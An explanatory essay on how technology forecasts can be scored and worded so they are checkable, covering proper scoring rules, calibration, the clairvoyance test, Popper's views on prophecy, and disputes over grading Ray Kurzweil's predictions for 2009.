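# Judging Technology Forecasts When the Outcomes Are Largely Unknown

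## What would it take to know that a forecast was accurate?

A technology forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, at some future time. Governments use these forecasts to plan research and companies use them to raise money, but few people later check whether they were accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past forecasts of ten years or more for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found no sign that anyone connected with the best-known studies had ever checked their predictions against what happened.

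Many of the methods for judging forecasts come from weather forecasters, who call the process of checking their forecasts verification. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research compares a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until its outcome is known. On this view, accuracy depends on both what a forecaster said and what then happened, so it can't be judged from the forecast alone. The largest claims about artificial intelligence (AI) can't yet be judged because their outcomes are still unknown. The same is true of many older claims about other technologies, even though the dates they were made for passed long ago.

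### Forecasts and prophecies

For scoring purposes, a forecast is a claim with a date and, ideally, a probability, such as "there is a 70% chance that most new cars sold in Germany in 2030 will be electric". A prophecy is a sweeping claim about where things are heading. In an interview with Nigel Warburton, *The best books on Prophecy* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz described prophecies as "grand predictions". She said nobody would naturally call a weather forecast a prophecy, but the claim that no white-collar or blue-collar jobs will exist in 15 years sounds much more like one. Véliz doesn't draw a hard line between the two, partly to stress that even scientific predictions are not facts. A prophecy can also be turned into a forecast. If the claim about jobs specified a calendar year and a statistical definition of a job, anyone could score it when that year arrived.

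According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, the philosopher of science contrasted conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") with unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). By Popper's definition, an astronomer's table of eclipses is a list of very reliable prophecies. He argued that astronomers can justifiably drop the "if" because they have laws of motion and know that the conditions those laws require hold in the solar system. He thought that history had no such laws. Technology forecasters often drop the "if" too, without saying which budgets, regulations or discoveries they are assuming.

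### Why one outcome says little

If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast was not necessarily wrong. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a roughly 30% chance of winning, and Trump won. When accused of failure, Silver replied, in remarks quoted by Big Think, that he considered the forecast a success because his model had given Trump a 30% chance when other people had said he had none.

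The defence is sound, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, but a forecaster who had said 20% or 45% could have made the same defence. A single outcome can still favour one forecast over another. Trump's victory was thirty times as probable on a 30% forecast as on a 1% forecast, so it is strong evidence against forecasts that his defeat was nearly certain. It was only 1.5 times as probable on a 45% forecast as on a 30% forecast, so it barely helps us choose between those two. One event can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

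Having more outcomes makes it easier to judge whether forecasts were accurate, but only slowly. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) imagine ten independent events, each forecast at 70%. Even if the forecasts are exactly right, the share of events that happen has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so any result from five in ten to nine in ten would be compatible with them. Forecasts of rare events are harder still to check, because a one-in-twenty surprise should happen about once in 80 years of presidential elections. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) state the consequence in their title, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Technology forecasts are even harder to check this way, because elections recur on a schedule but a given machine is invented only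 once.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Judging a set of forecasts requires a rule that turns probabilities and outcomes into a number. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the most widely used one in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that under many scoring systems a forecaster could do better by studying the scoring formula than by studying the weather, and would end up forecasting something other than what he expected. Brier wanted a score that did not encourage this "hedging".

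In its modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2. As *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes, people now commonly use the name for half that quantity.)

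If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who said 70% every time is off by 0.3 on those seven and by 0.7 on the other three. The squares of these gaps are 0.09 and 0.49, so the average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 50% every time has a squared gap of 0.25 on every event, so the average is also 0.25. The 70% forecasts were better by only 0.04 over these ten events, even though the two opinions seem far apart.

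The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Someone who gave 70% to an event that occurred scores −log 0.7, and someone who gave 70% to an event that failed to occur scores −log 0.3. Again lower is better. For the same ten events, with natural logarithms:

| Probability given every time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
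|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Both rules score the 70% forecast best, but they differ on the overconfident forecaster. Under the Brier score, saying 90% turns out exactly as bad as saying 50%. Under the logarithmic score it is clearly worse, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong even once receives an infinite penalty that no later forecast can offset. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that such differences in how rules rank imperfect forecasters do not go away even with unlimited data. Evaluators therefore have to choose a rule, preferably before they see the results. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

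### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Both scores are examples of a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose she believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. She expects a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$, and of $p^2$ otherwise, which comes to

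$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Her choice of $p$ doesn't affect the last term, which reflects her uncertainty. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Squaring the gap matters because a penalty equal to the plain gap between probability and outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 by reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that the equivalent rule for continuous quantities, the linear score, fails in the same way despite its intuitive appeal. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, lists the linear score among the improper rules still in common use.

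Counting hits and misses has a different defect. If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", a forecaster who said 51% gets the same credit as one who said 99%, so neither has a reason to choose the number carefully. Most newspaper tallies of who "got it right" work this way.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but a forecaster with foolish beliefs can report them honestly and still score badly. A prize for first place also changes the incentive, because forecasters then want to maximise their chance of winning rather than their expected score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. In a crowded field, a bold bet on one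 big uncertainty is more likely to win than a set of honest probabilities. People who forecast for attention have much the same incentive.

### Calibration and baselines

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives 70% will happen. People usually have calibration in mind when they ask whether someone's probabilities can be trusted, but it is a surprisingly weak test on its own. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no help in picking out the winner. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is plainly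 more useful. Her Brier score is only slightly better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the forecaster who gave everyone 1% (lower is better).

Brier gave an earlier example with rain forecasts, in which it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could do no better than say 30% each time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale and 0.21 on the modern one. The ten events above gave the same 0.21 for the same reason. The actual forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, less than half as much, because he gave higher probabilities of rain on the occasions when it rained.

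The constant 30% is a baseline, a simple forecast that a skilled forecaster should beat. Meteorologists commonly use two baselines: persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today, and climatology, the long-run average for the place and season. Guidance from the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research distinguishes accuracy, which is closeness to what happened, from skill, which is accuracy relative to a baseline. Forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season are very accurate but show no skill, because climatology gives the same forecast.

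Without a baseline, a good score may mean only that the questions were easy. A forecaster who always states the correct long-run frequency $b$ of an event expects a Brier score of $b(1-b)$. That is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so anyone can improve their average score by answering more questions about unlikely events. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions. The usual fix is to report the percentage improvement over a baseline, but they warn that this measure is generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. This means forecasters can sometimes expect a better result by misstating their beliefs, though the gain from doing so shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

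The natural baselines for technology forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues", but they are often missing. The Open Philanthropy review found that old long-range forecasts rarely came with probabilities or any rival forecast for comparison. The lack of probabilities is as damaging as the lack of a baseline, because having half of one's predictions come true is a fine record for someone who gave each a 50% chance but a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%.

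### Five ways the facts can be unknown

All of these calculations contain the outcome, $y$. Somebody has to decide what happened, and forecasters call that decision the question's resolution. Wrong resolutions add noise to the scores, and they can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Paleka and colleagues show that when a constant share of resolutions is wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by moving her extreme probabilities towards the middle than by reporting what she believes, so the rule is no longer strictly proper. They cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions. An outcome can also be missing altogether, for several different reasons, and more than one may apply to the same forecast.

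The simplest reason a forecast's accuracy may be unknown is that its date has not come. A forecast that human jobs will have vanished by 2041, for example, can't be scored until 2041.

Some forecasts remain impossible to check after their date has passed, because the public can't find out whether the event happened. Suppose someone predicted that an intelligence agency would have a quantum computer able to break bank encryption by 2025. The people who know whether this happened have good reason to keep it secret. Poor records can also make a forecast hard to check. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000 was fairly precise, but the researchers who tried to check it for the Open Philanthropy review had to guess because their sources gave figures for other years.

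Other forecasts are hard to judge because their wording is ambiguous, even when the facts are known. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The history of the internet is well documented, but the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. It therefore fails what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, which a forecast passes only if someone who knew the whole future could judge it without first asking what it means.

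A forecast can also lapse because its condition was never met. For example, an engineer might have said in 1966 that astronauts would reach Mars by 1985 if the United States kept spending on space at that year's rate. Nobody reached Mars, but the engineer would have been neither right nor wrong, because the spending fell.

Last, some outcomes can never be observed. Suppose a forecaster says that some computer will have conscious experiences by 2050. If no outward test can settle whether a thing is conscious, neither waiting nor access to archives will show whether the forecast was right. Tighter wording could help only by replacing the claim with a different, measurable one. Researchers have devised ways to score people without outcomes by comparing their reports with one another, and for a claim like this one, those reports may be all there is to compare.

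## What makes a prediction checkable rather than vague?

A forecaster can't control when a prediction comes due or whether the evidence is public, but she can control how she words it. She has to do this before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards her supporters and critics will each prefer the reading that suits them.

### The clairvoyance test

The usual check on wording comes from decision analysis, a discipline that helps organisations make choices under uncertainty. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) describes an imaginary clairvoyant who can accurately answer any question about the future but has no expertise or analytical ability. A question passes if she can answer it without asking anything first. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, called this the clarity test in *Decision Analysis* (1988) and wrote that it makes sure "we know what we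 are talking about".

The test is strict because the clairvoyant has no expertise. An expert would guess what the questioner probably meant, but the clairvoyant can only look up the answer. SmartOrg's example is a company's production costs in 2010. Most managers would think "production costs" clear enough, but before looking up the figure in that year's annual report, the clairvoyant would have to ask whether the questioner wants today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs.

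Questions about AI are often too vague to check. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide to writing questions for forecasters, includes the example "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant who could inspect every computer in 2040 could not answer this without definitions of "goal" and "supplied." For example, if programmers tell a chess program to win and it sets out to trap the opponent's queen, it is unclear whether they supplied that goal.

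Another of the guide's examples is whether the United States will decline as a world power. The guide suggests splitting this into several narrower questions, such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. That question still needs to specify which GDP measure it uses, because the IMF publishes GDP both at market exchange rates and adjusted for price differences between countries, and China has led on the adjusted figures for about a decade.

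### The parts of a checkable question

A forecast's resolution criteria are the written terms for ruling it true or false. A full set specifies the event, the threshold, the date, the source, the judge and a fallback. For example, the forecast that most new cars sold in Germany in 2030 will be electric includes an event, a threshold and a date, but no source, judge or fallback.

The event is the sale of an electric car, and the clairvoyant would ask whether plug-in hybrids count. The threshold is "most", which presumably means more than half of the cars rather than of the money spent on them. The forecast gives 2030 as the year of the sales, but the judge also needs a date for the ruling, because statistics come out later and agencies revise them.

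*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting company FutureSearch, advises writers to name the document or announcement that would prove the event happened. For a forecast of German car sales, the obvious choice is the German motor authority's count of new registrations, though this changes the question slightly because dealers sometimes register cars they haven't yet sold. The psychologist Philip Tetlock also named a source in his long study of expert political judgment, using the CIA Factbook as the authority when he asked whether certain states would deploy nuclear or biological weapons.

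Somebody has to read the source and give a ruling, and that judge needs a fallback in case the source has disappeared or changed its definitions. Long-range forecasts need a fallback most. The Open Philanthropy review warns that a government agency may no longer reliably measure a quantity by the time a forecast about it falls due. The fallback might be to use a second source, ask a panel of experts, or cancel the question, in which case nobody gets a score.

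### Precise and vague forecasts from the past

Luke Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy includes both old forecasts that anyone could judge and some too vague for anyone to judge. A precise one from 1980 was that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure for 2000 was a little under 6.2 billion, so the forecast was about 3% too high. Whether that counts as correct depends on the margin of error, which the forecaster didn't give. A single number for a continuous quantity is almost never exactly right, so a grader should measure how far off it was. The forecaster can also give a range, as in a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

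A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 has a clear threshold. The concentration in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was false, but recording only "false" leaves out how close it came.

Most of Muehlhauser's vague examples date from 1964; the one about farms is from 1983.

| Forecast | Words that fail | What the clairvoyant would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
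| A central data store with wide access will be in use between 1971 and 1991 | "central", "wide" | Is a network of many computers central? How many people need access? |
| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available in 2000 | "general" | Does this mean one vaccine for everything, one for several diseases, or several that most people receive? |
| By 2000 automation will have advanced from many menial robot services to high-IQ machines | "many", "menial", "high-IQ" | Is it enough to do well on IQ tests, or to beat people at chess? |
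| Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988 | "reliable" | How accurate must they be, and how many days ahead? |
| Large corporate farms with absentee owners will not make up a significant number of farms before 2000 | "large", "significant" | How many acres, and what share of farms? |

Nearly all the words that make a forecast uncheckable are adjectives that describe an amount without giving it. Sometimes the verdict depends on how a term is defined. If a high-IQ machine is one that can beat the world chess champion, the forecast of high-IQ machines came true when IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, three years before the forecast's deadline. The forecast failed if the machine also had to be able to learn any clerical job. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, have the same weakness because definitions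 of AGI differ.

The 1964 forecasters had some excuse for being vague, because long-range forecasts often concern technologies or measures that nobody has yet defined well, and in 1964 there were no internet users to count. As Muehlhauser points out, a vague forecast is still uncontroversially true or false if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Someone who predicted in 1964 that telephones would be "widespread" in America in 2000 was right on any reasonable reading. When reasonable readings give different answers, the verdict depends on the grader, as it has with many predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

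### Popper on prophecy

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail. He thought astrologers could explain away any failure because their prophecies were too vague to conflict with events.

Popper's counterexample was Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implied that stars seen close to the sun would appear to have moved slightly away from it. Astronomers could check this only during an eclipse, and Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919. If the stars had not appeared to move, the theory would have been refuted. Popper admitted in a footnote that classical physics could also yield about half of the effect, provided light behaved like a stream of projectiles. To distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, the prediction therefore had to specify how much gravity bends starlight.

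Popper concluded that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people without the theory would have expected something else. Forecasters apply a similar standard when they compare a forecast with a baseline such as "no change". He thought Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false, and he criticised Marx's followers for then reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence until they agreed. To prevent this, he wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, as forecasters do for a single forecast when they set resolution criteria.

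Popper's distinction between conditional predictions and unconditional prophecies concerns the grounds for a claim rather than its wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought long-term unconditional prophecies could be justified only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", such as the solar system. Human society is none of these. He accepted that history contains trends, but a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. He also argued that a society cannot scientifically predict its own future knowledge, so it cannot predict a history that depends on that knowledge.

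The argument about knowledge does not rule out technology forecasting. A forecaster can predict that cars will average 28 miles per gallon without knowing how engineers will build the engines. A trend that can't justify certainty may still justify a probability, and scores will show over time whether such probabilities are any good. A claim can also be checkable without being well founded. "Nobody in Germany will have an office job in 2040" may have no basis, but anyone could check it in 2040. "If computing keeps getting cheaper, society will be transformed" has the conditional form that Popper preferred, but it is too vague to ever check.

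The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that a single failed prediction rarely refutes a major theory. Astronomers found Neptune where Newton's theory implied it would be. Lakatos argued that if they hadn't found it, they would have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids for hiding it and kept the theory. Similarly, a missed date shows that a technology forecast was false, but the forecaster can blame regulation or a recession and keep her general view of progress.

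### What people mean by "likely"

A forecast can define an event exactly and still be vague if it says only that the event is "likely". SmartOrg has asked senior executives at seminars to put a range of probabilities on such words. Their answers varied so much that, for a group as a whole, "likely" and "very likely" differed very little. In any group of moderate size, some people gave ranges for the same word that didn't overlap. For example, one person might take "unlikely" to mean 20% to 30%, and another less than 5%. SmartOrg acknowledges that the exercise wasn't rigorous, but reports seeing both results consistently.

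Their textbook illustrates the danger with a company preparing a bid. The head of marketing says a rival is "quite likely" to bid higher, meaning a chance of 60% to 80%, but the company's president takes it to mean 90% to 95%. If the rival then bids lower, a forecast of 70% gets a Brier penalty of 0.49, and a forecast of 95% gets 0.90. A grader who had only the words "quite likely" wouldn't know which penalty to record.

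"Possible" is worse because it is compatible with any probability above zero. A forecaster who calls something possible can take credit if it happens and can't be wrong if it doesn't. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters who gave any degree of confidence tended to use words like these. He mentions a proposal to infer probabilities from forecasters' language, but wants more validation before relying on it. According to Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, American intelligence agencies instead moved from a five-point verbal scale to a seven-point scale, then gave each point a numerical meaning.

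### Scoring a range of probabilities

Sometimes a forecaster says "likely" because she has no single number in mind. If she thinks the evidence supports anything from 50% to 70%, reporting that range would be more honest than choosing 60%, but the range is hard to score. A scoring rule is proper if honesty does at least as well as any other report, and strictly proper if honesty does better. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no strictly proper rule exists for such forecasts in the basic setting, and that a rule can be proper only if it gives the same score whatever the forecaster reports. Several earlier papers had reached similar results.

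In their set-up, the forecaster's belief is a set of probabilities $P$. She reports a set $Q$, which may or may not be $P$, and receives a score $s(Q,o)$ when the outcome is $o$. Higher scores are better here. The rule is proper if, for every possible $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[s(P,o)] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[s(Q,o)] \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in } P$$

To be strictly proper, the rule must also give the honest report a strictly higher expected score for at least one $p$ in $P$.

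Comparing two forecasters shows why this is impossible. Ann believes the probability is between 50% and 70%. Bob has no idea, so his honest report is "0% to 100%". A proper rule must give Ann's range an expected score at least as good as Bob's at every probability from 50% to 70%, and Bob's range an expected score at least as good as Ann's at every probability from 0% to 100%. The two reports must therefore have equal expected scores everywhere from 50% to 70%, so Ann gains nothing by giving her narrower range instead of Bob's.

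The theorem assumes that a forecaster prefers one report to another only if the first does at least as well under every probability she considers possible. If one report is better at 50% and the other at 70%, she can't choose between them. The theorem also assumes that the scoring involves no chance and that nobody has told her how they will use the forecast.

Singh and colleagues avoid the result by changing these last two assumptions. The person who will act on the forecast first tells the forecaster how he will turn a range into a decision, for instance by averaging it or by planning for the worst case. He then pays her a share of whatever he gains. She can now compare any two reports, and an honest one does at least as well as any other, but a dishonest one can do equally well. If he always uses the midpoint, "50% to 70%" and "55% to 65%" both become 60% and earn the same. So he instead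 chooses at random how much weight to give each end of the range. He tells her in advance only how likely each weighting is, and picks one after she reports. The rule is then strictly proper, meaning that misstating either end lowers her expected payment, provided that every weighting has some chance of being picked and he has a single best action at each probability.

This method would suit a paid adviser with one client better than a public forecaster whose readers all use the forecast differently. It also deals only with vague probabilities. The event must still be clearly defined, because the score depends on the outcome, so the method wouldn't help with a vague term like "wide access".

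### What precise questions miss

A precise question can still miss what the person asking it cares about. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such questions "misaligned" and separates them from ambiguous ones. The GDP question is misaligned if the real concern is American power, because a fall in the dollar could move the country out of first place at market exchange rates while its armed forces and alliances stayed the same. Likewise, if the 1964 forecaster had replaced "high-IQ machines" with "a machine that scores 130 on a standard IQ test", engineers could have built a program that reached that score and did nothing else.

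Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the eurozone is stable, but the organisers of a forecasting tournament can only ask something like where Spanish bond yields will be on a given date. Some critics compare such tournaments to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Even when a question is precise, forecasters may answer a different one. Forecasters in Tetlock's project had to predict whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some answered as if the question were whether Israel had killed him, and said no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways.

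Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of precise questions about one large issue. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, he would ask about clashes with Japan over disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, military spending and several other indicators. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that each indicator should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with the other indicators. In one of their examples, experts in 2015 nominated three early warning signs for a scenario in which AI causes major dislocation in white-collar work by about 2040.

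When Tetlock presented the idea of using a cluster of small questions to help answer a large one, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that separate incidents might not mean that a country was more aggressive. He agreed, and claimed only that the answers would shift the odds. A cluster is therefore useful evidence about the large question, but someone still has to decide how much each answer counts.

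Imprecise forecasts also have a legitimate use. Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants were imprecise because the factors that mattered most were impossible or too expensive to pin down. Colleagues can still learn from such a forecast what its author expects. But the author can't fairly claim it later as a success, knowing that nobody may ever be able to judge it.

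### Leaving the verdict to a human judge

A forecaster can also keep the loose wording and name a judge or panel to interpret it. She writes down the claim, perhaps with her reasoning and some examples of what would and wouldn't count, and forecasts how that judge or panel will rule on a particular date. Muehlhauser thinks this could make almost any vague forecast precise, though often at a prohibitive cost.

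His example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "low-energy nuclear reactions", a supposed new source of energy. Forecasters had to say whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its device generated substantial excess heat. The word "convincing" would normally fail the clairvoyance test, but the question named two people, Huw Price and Carl Shulman, to settle it, and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed, so a clairvoyant could look up the ruling.

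The drawback is that forecasters must predict the judges as well as the technology. Someone who is sure the devices don't work might still worry that a judge is easily impressed. A judge may also refuse to rule or be unable to. Tetlock describes a similar method in which forecasters predict whether a panel of experts will consider Russia more aggressive at the end of 2016 than in 2015. The panel's opinion is the only definition of "more aggressive." A forecaster who scores well has predicted the experts' opinion, which is good evidence about Russia only if the experts are good judges of Russia.

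### Two questions about office work

The claim that "AI agents will soon do most office work" is too vague to check. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Even a clairvoyant would have to ask what "soon" means, which country the claim covers, whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or jobs, and whether an agent "does" work that a person then checks. A forecaster could make the claim checkable by tying it to employment statistics or to a practical test.

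| Part | Jobs question | Tasks question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Employment in US office and administrative support occupations falls | AI agents complete real office tasks without human help |
| Threshold | Less than half the May 2025 level | Supervisors accept more than half of 500 tasks, drawn at random from office workers' records |
| Date | May 2031, with a ruling by the end of 2032 | A test during 2031, with a ruling by the end of 2032 |
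| Source | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational employment estimates | The testers' published results |
| Judge | The question's author, who reads off the two figures | For each task, three supervisors who don't know whether a person or an agent did it |
| Fallback | The government's household survey; if that has also stopped, cancel | Cancel if nobody has run the test |

The jobs question is easy to settle, but it measures how many people are employed rather than how much work agents do. Companies might hand most tasks to agents and keep their staff to check the results, in which case the original claim would be true but the answer to the question would be no. Employment could also halve because companies moved the work abroad. And the category leaves out lawyers, accountants and managers, who do a lot of office work.

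The tasks question is closer to the work itself, but it measures what agents can do, and the claim was about what they will do. Companies may choose not to use capable agents because of cost or legal liability. The tasks are also already defined, so the test leaves out noticing what needs doing, which is part of office work. Each task counts equally, so a two-minute email counts as much as a week spent on a budget. The test also needs funding.

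The two answers would be more informative together than either alone. If agents passed the test and employment barely changed, for example, the claim would look right about the technology and doubtful about its use. But the person who made the claim could still object that neither question captured what he meant, unless he had accepted both beforehand. Tetlock would like public commentators to propose such questions themselves and say how far the answers would change their minds. He doubts that many famous ones will agree, because their followers already expect them to do well, so the results could hurt their reputations but probably not improve them.

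## Who decides whether a loosely worded prediction came true?

When a prediction comes without resolution criteria, whoever grades it has to supply them afterwards, and graders often choose different ones. The best-documented example is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil has graded his own predictions for 2009, and outsiders have graded those for both 2009 and 2019.

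### Two sets of grades for 2009

Kurzweil first scored himself in January 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year. By his count, 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, which made 102 out of 108, or 94%. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a score of 127 out of 147, or 86%.

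Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to work through them in random order. They marked each statement true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide", and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. One volunteer graded all 172 and the others at least ten each, which produced 531 judgments. Of these, 42% were true (27%) or weakly true (15%), 46% were false or weakly false, and 11% were "cannot decide". A second group, from a volunteering website called Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong gave their grades less weight because that exercise lacked blinding and randomisation.

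Doubtful cases can't explain the difference. Even if Kurzweil got credit for every statement the nine volunteers couldn't decide on, he would score only 53%.

Much of the disagreement is about what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He counts this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves while running. Most people would not say that a phone in a shirt pocket is embedded in the shirt. He had also written that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he defended this by pointing to image sensors. The science journalist John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that such chips would have only about 6% of the market outside memory even by 2015. When a critic objected that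 displays didn't project images onto people's eyes, Kurzweil replied that a few did and that he had never said they would be common. Rennie found it hard to reconcile defences that depend on exact wording with Kurzweil's complaint that his critics read him too literally.

Reading a prediction loosely can make it true but worthless. In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010 into clothing and the environment. If smartphones count as computers that have disappeared, then, as Rennie pointed out, this had already happened by the time of the talk, because BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002. On that reading, a forecast of "no change" would have been just as accurate.

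The outside volunteers may have made mistakes too. Readers who commented on Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers didn't know how far a technology had spread, or had misunderstood an unclear sentence. One reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments to see how many would change their minds. This would help separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about wording, but Armstrong's results don't include such a test.

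Kurzweil's high marks for himself are not unusual. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines reported grading the forecasts for 2025 that he and his colleagues made in the 1990s. He judged 66% of them correct and another 22% "essentially correct", a total of 88%.

### Choices that change the score

Kurzweil and Armstrong counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in the same book for the same year because they divided its sentences differently. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Splitting the sentence therefore gives Kurzweil one correct prediction out of two instead of a single failed one, even though he was right only that local roads would mostly stay the same.

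Rennie noticed that Kurzweil often joined a plainly correct statement to a more doubtful one. Suppose a book contains ten such sentences, each half right. The forecaster scores 0% if both halves must be true, 50% if the grader splits them, and 100% if "partially correct" counts as a success. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If three statements depend on a fourth that proves false, one mistake counts as four. In either case the statements aren't independent. Predictions about the speed of laptop chips and of supercomputer chips will mostly succeed or fail together, so 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 separate tests.

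The treatment of partial credit matters almost as much. Armstrong's figure of 42% is based on counting "weakly true" as a success and "cannot decide" as a failure. Counting only "true" as a success would give 27% for the same 531 judgments. Leaving out the undecided ones instead would give 48%, as would a sliding scale that awards three-quarters of a point for "weakly true", half for "cannot decide" and a quarter for "weakly false".

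Kurzweil argues that a prediction for 2009 that comes true a few years late is essentially correct, because he specified decades rather than years. But many of his predictions are about technologies that people will keep using once they adopt them, so if lateness carries no penalty, his score is almost certain to rise over time. He could also get credit for predictions that come true by accident. For example, he predicted that most teaching would be remote by 2019, which was false that year but true in 2020, when a pandemic closed the schools.

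Kurzweil says he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his products to suit the world that existed when he finished them. Dates matter because an inventor who relied on a forecast that was five years early could lose his company. A grader who recorded how late each prediction came true would not have to mark it simply right or wrong.

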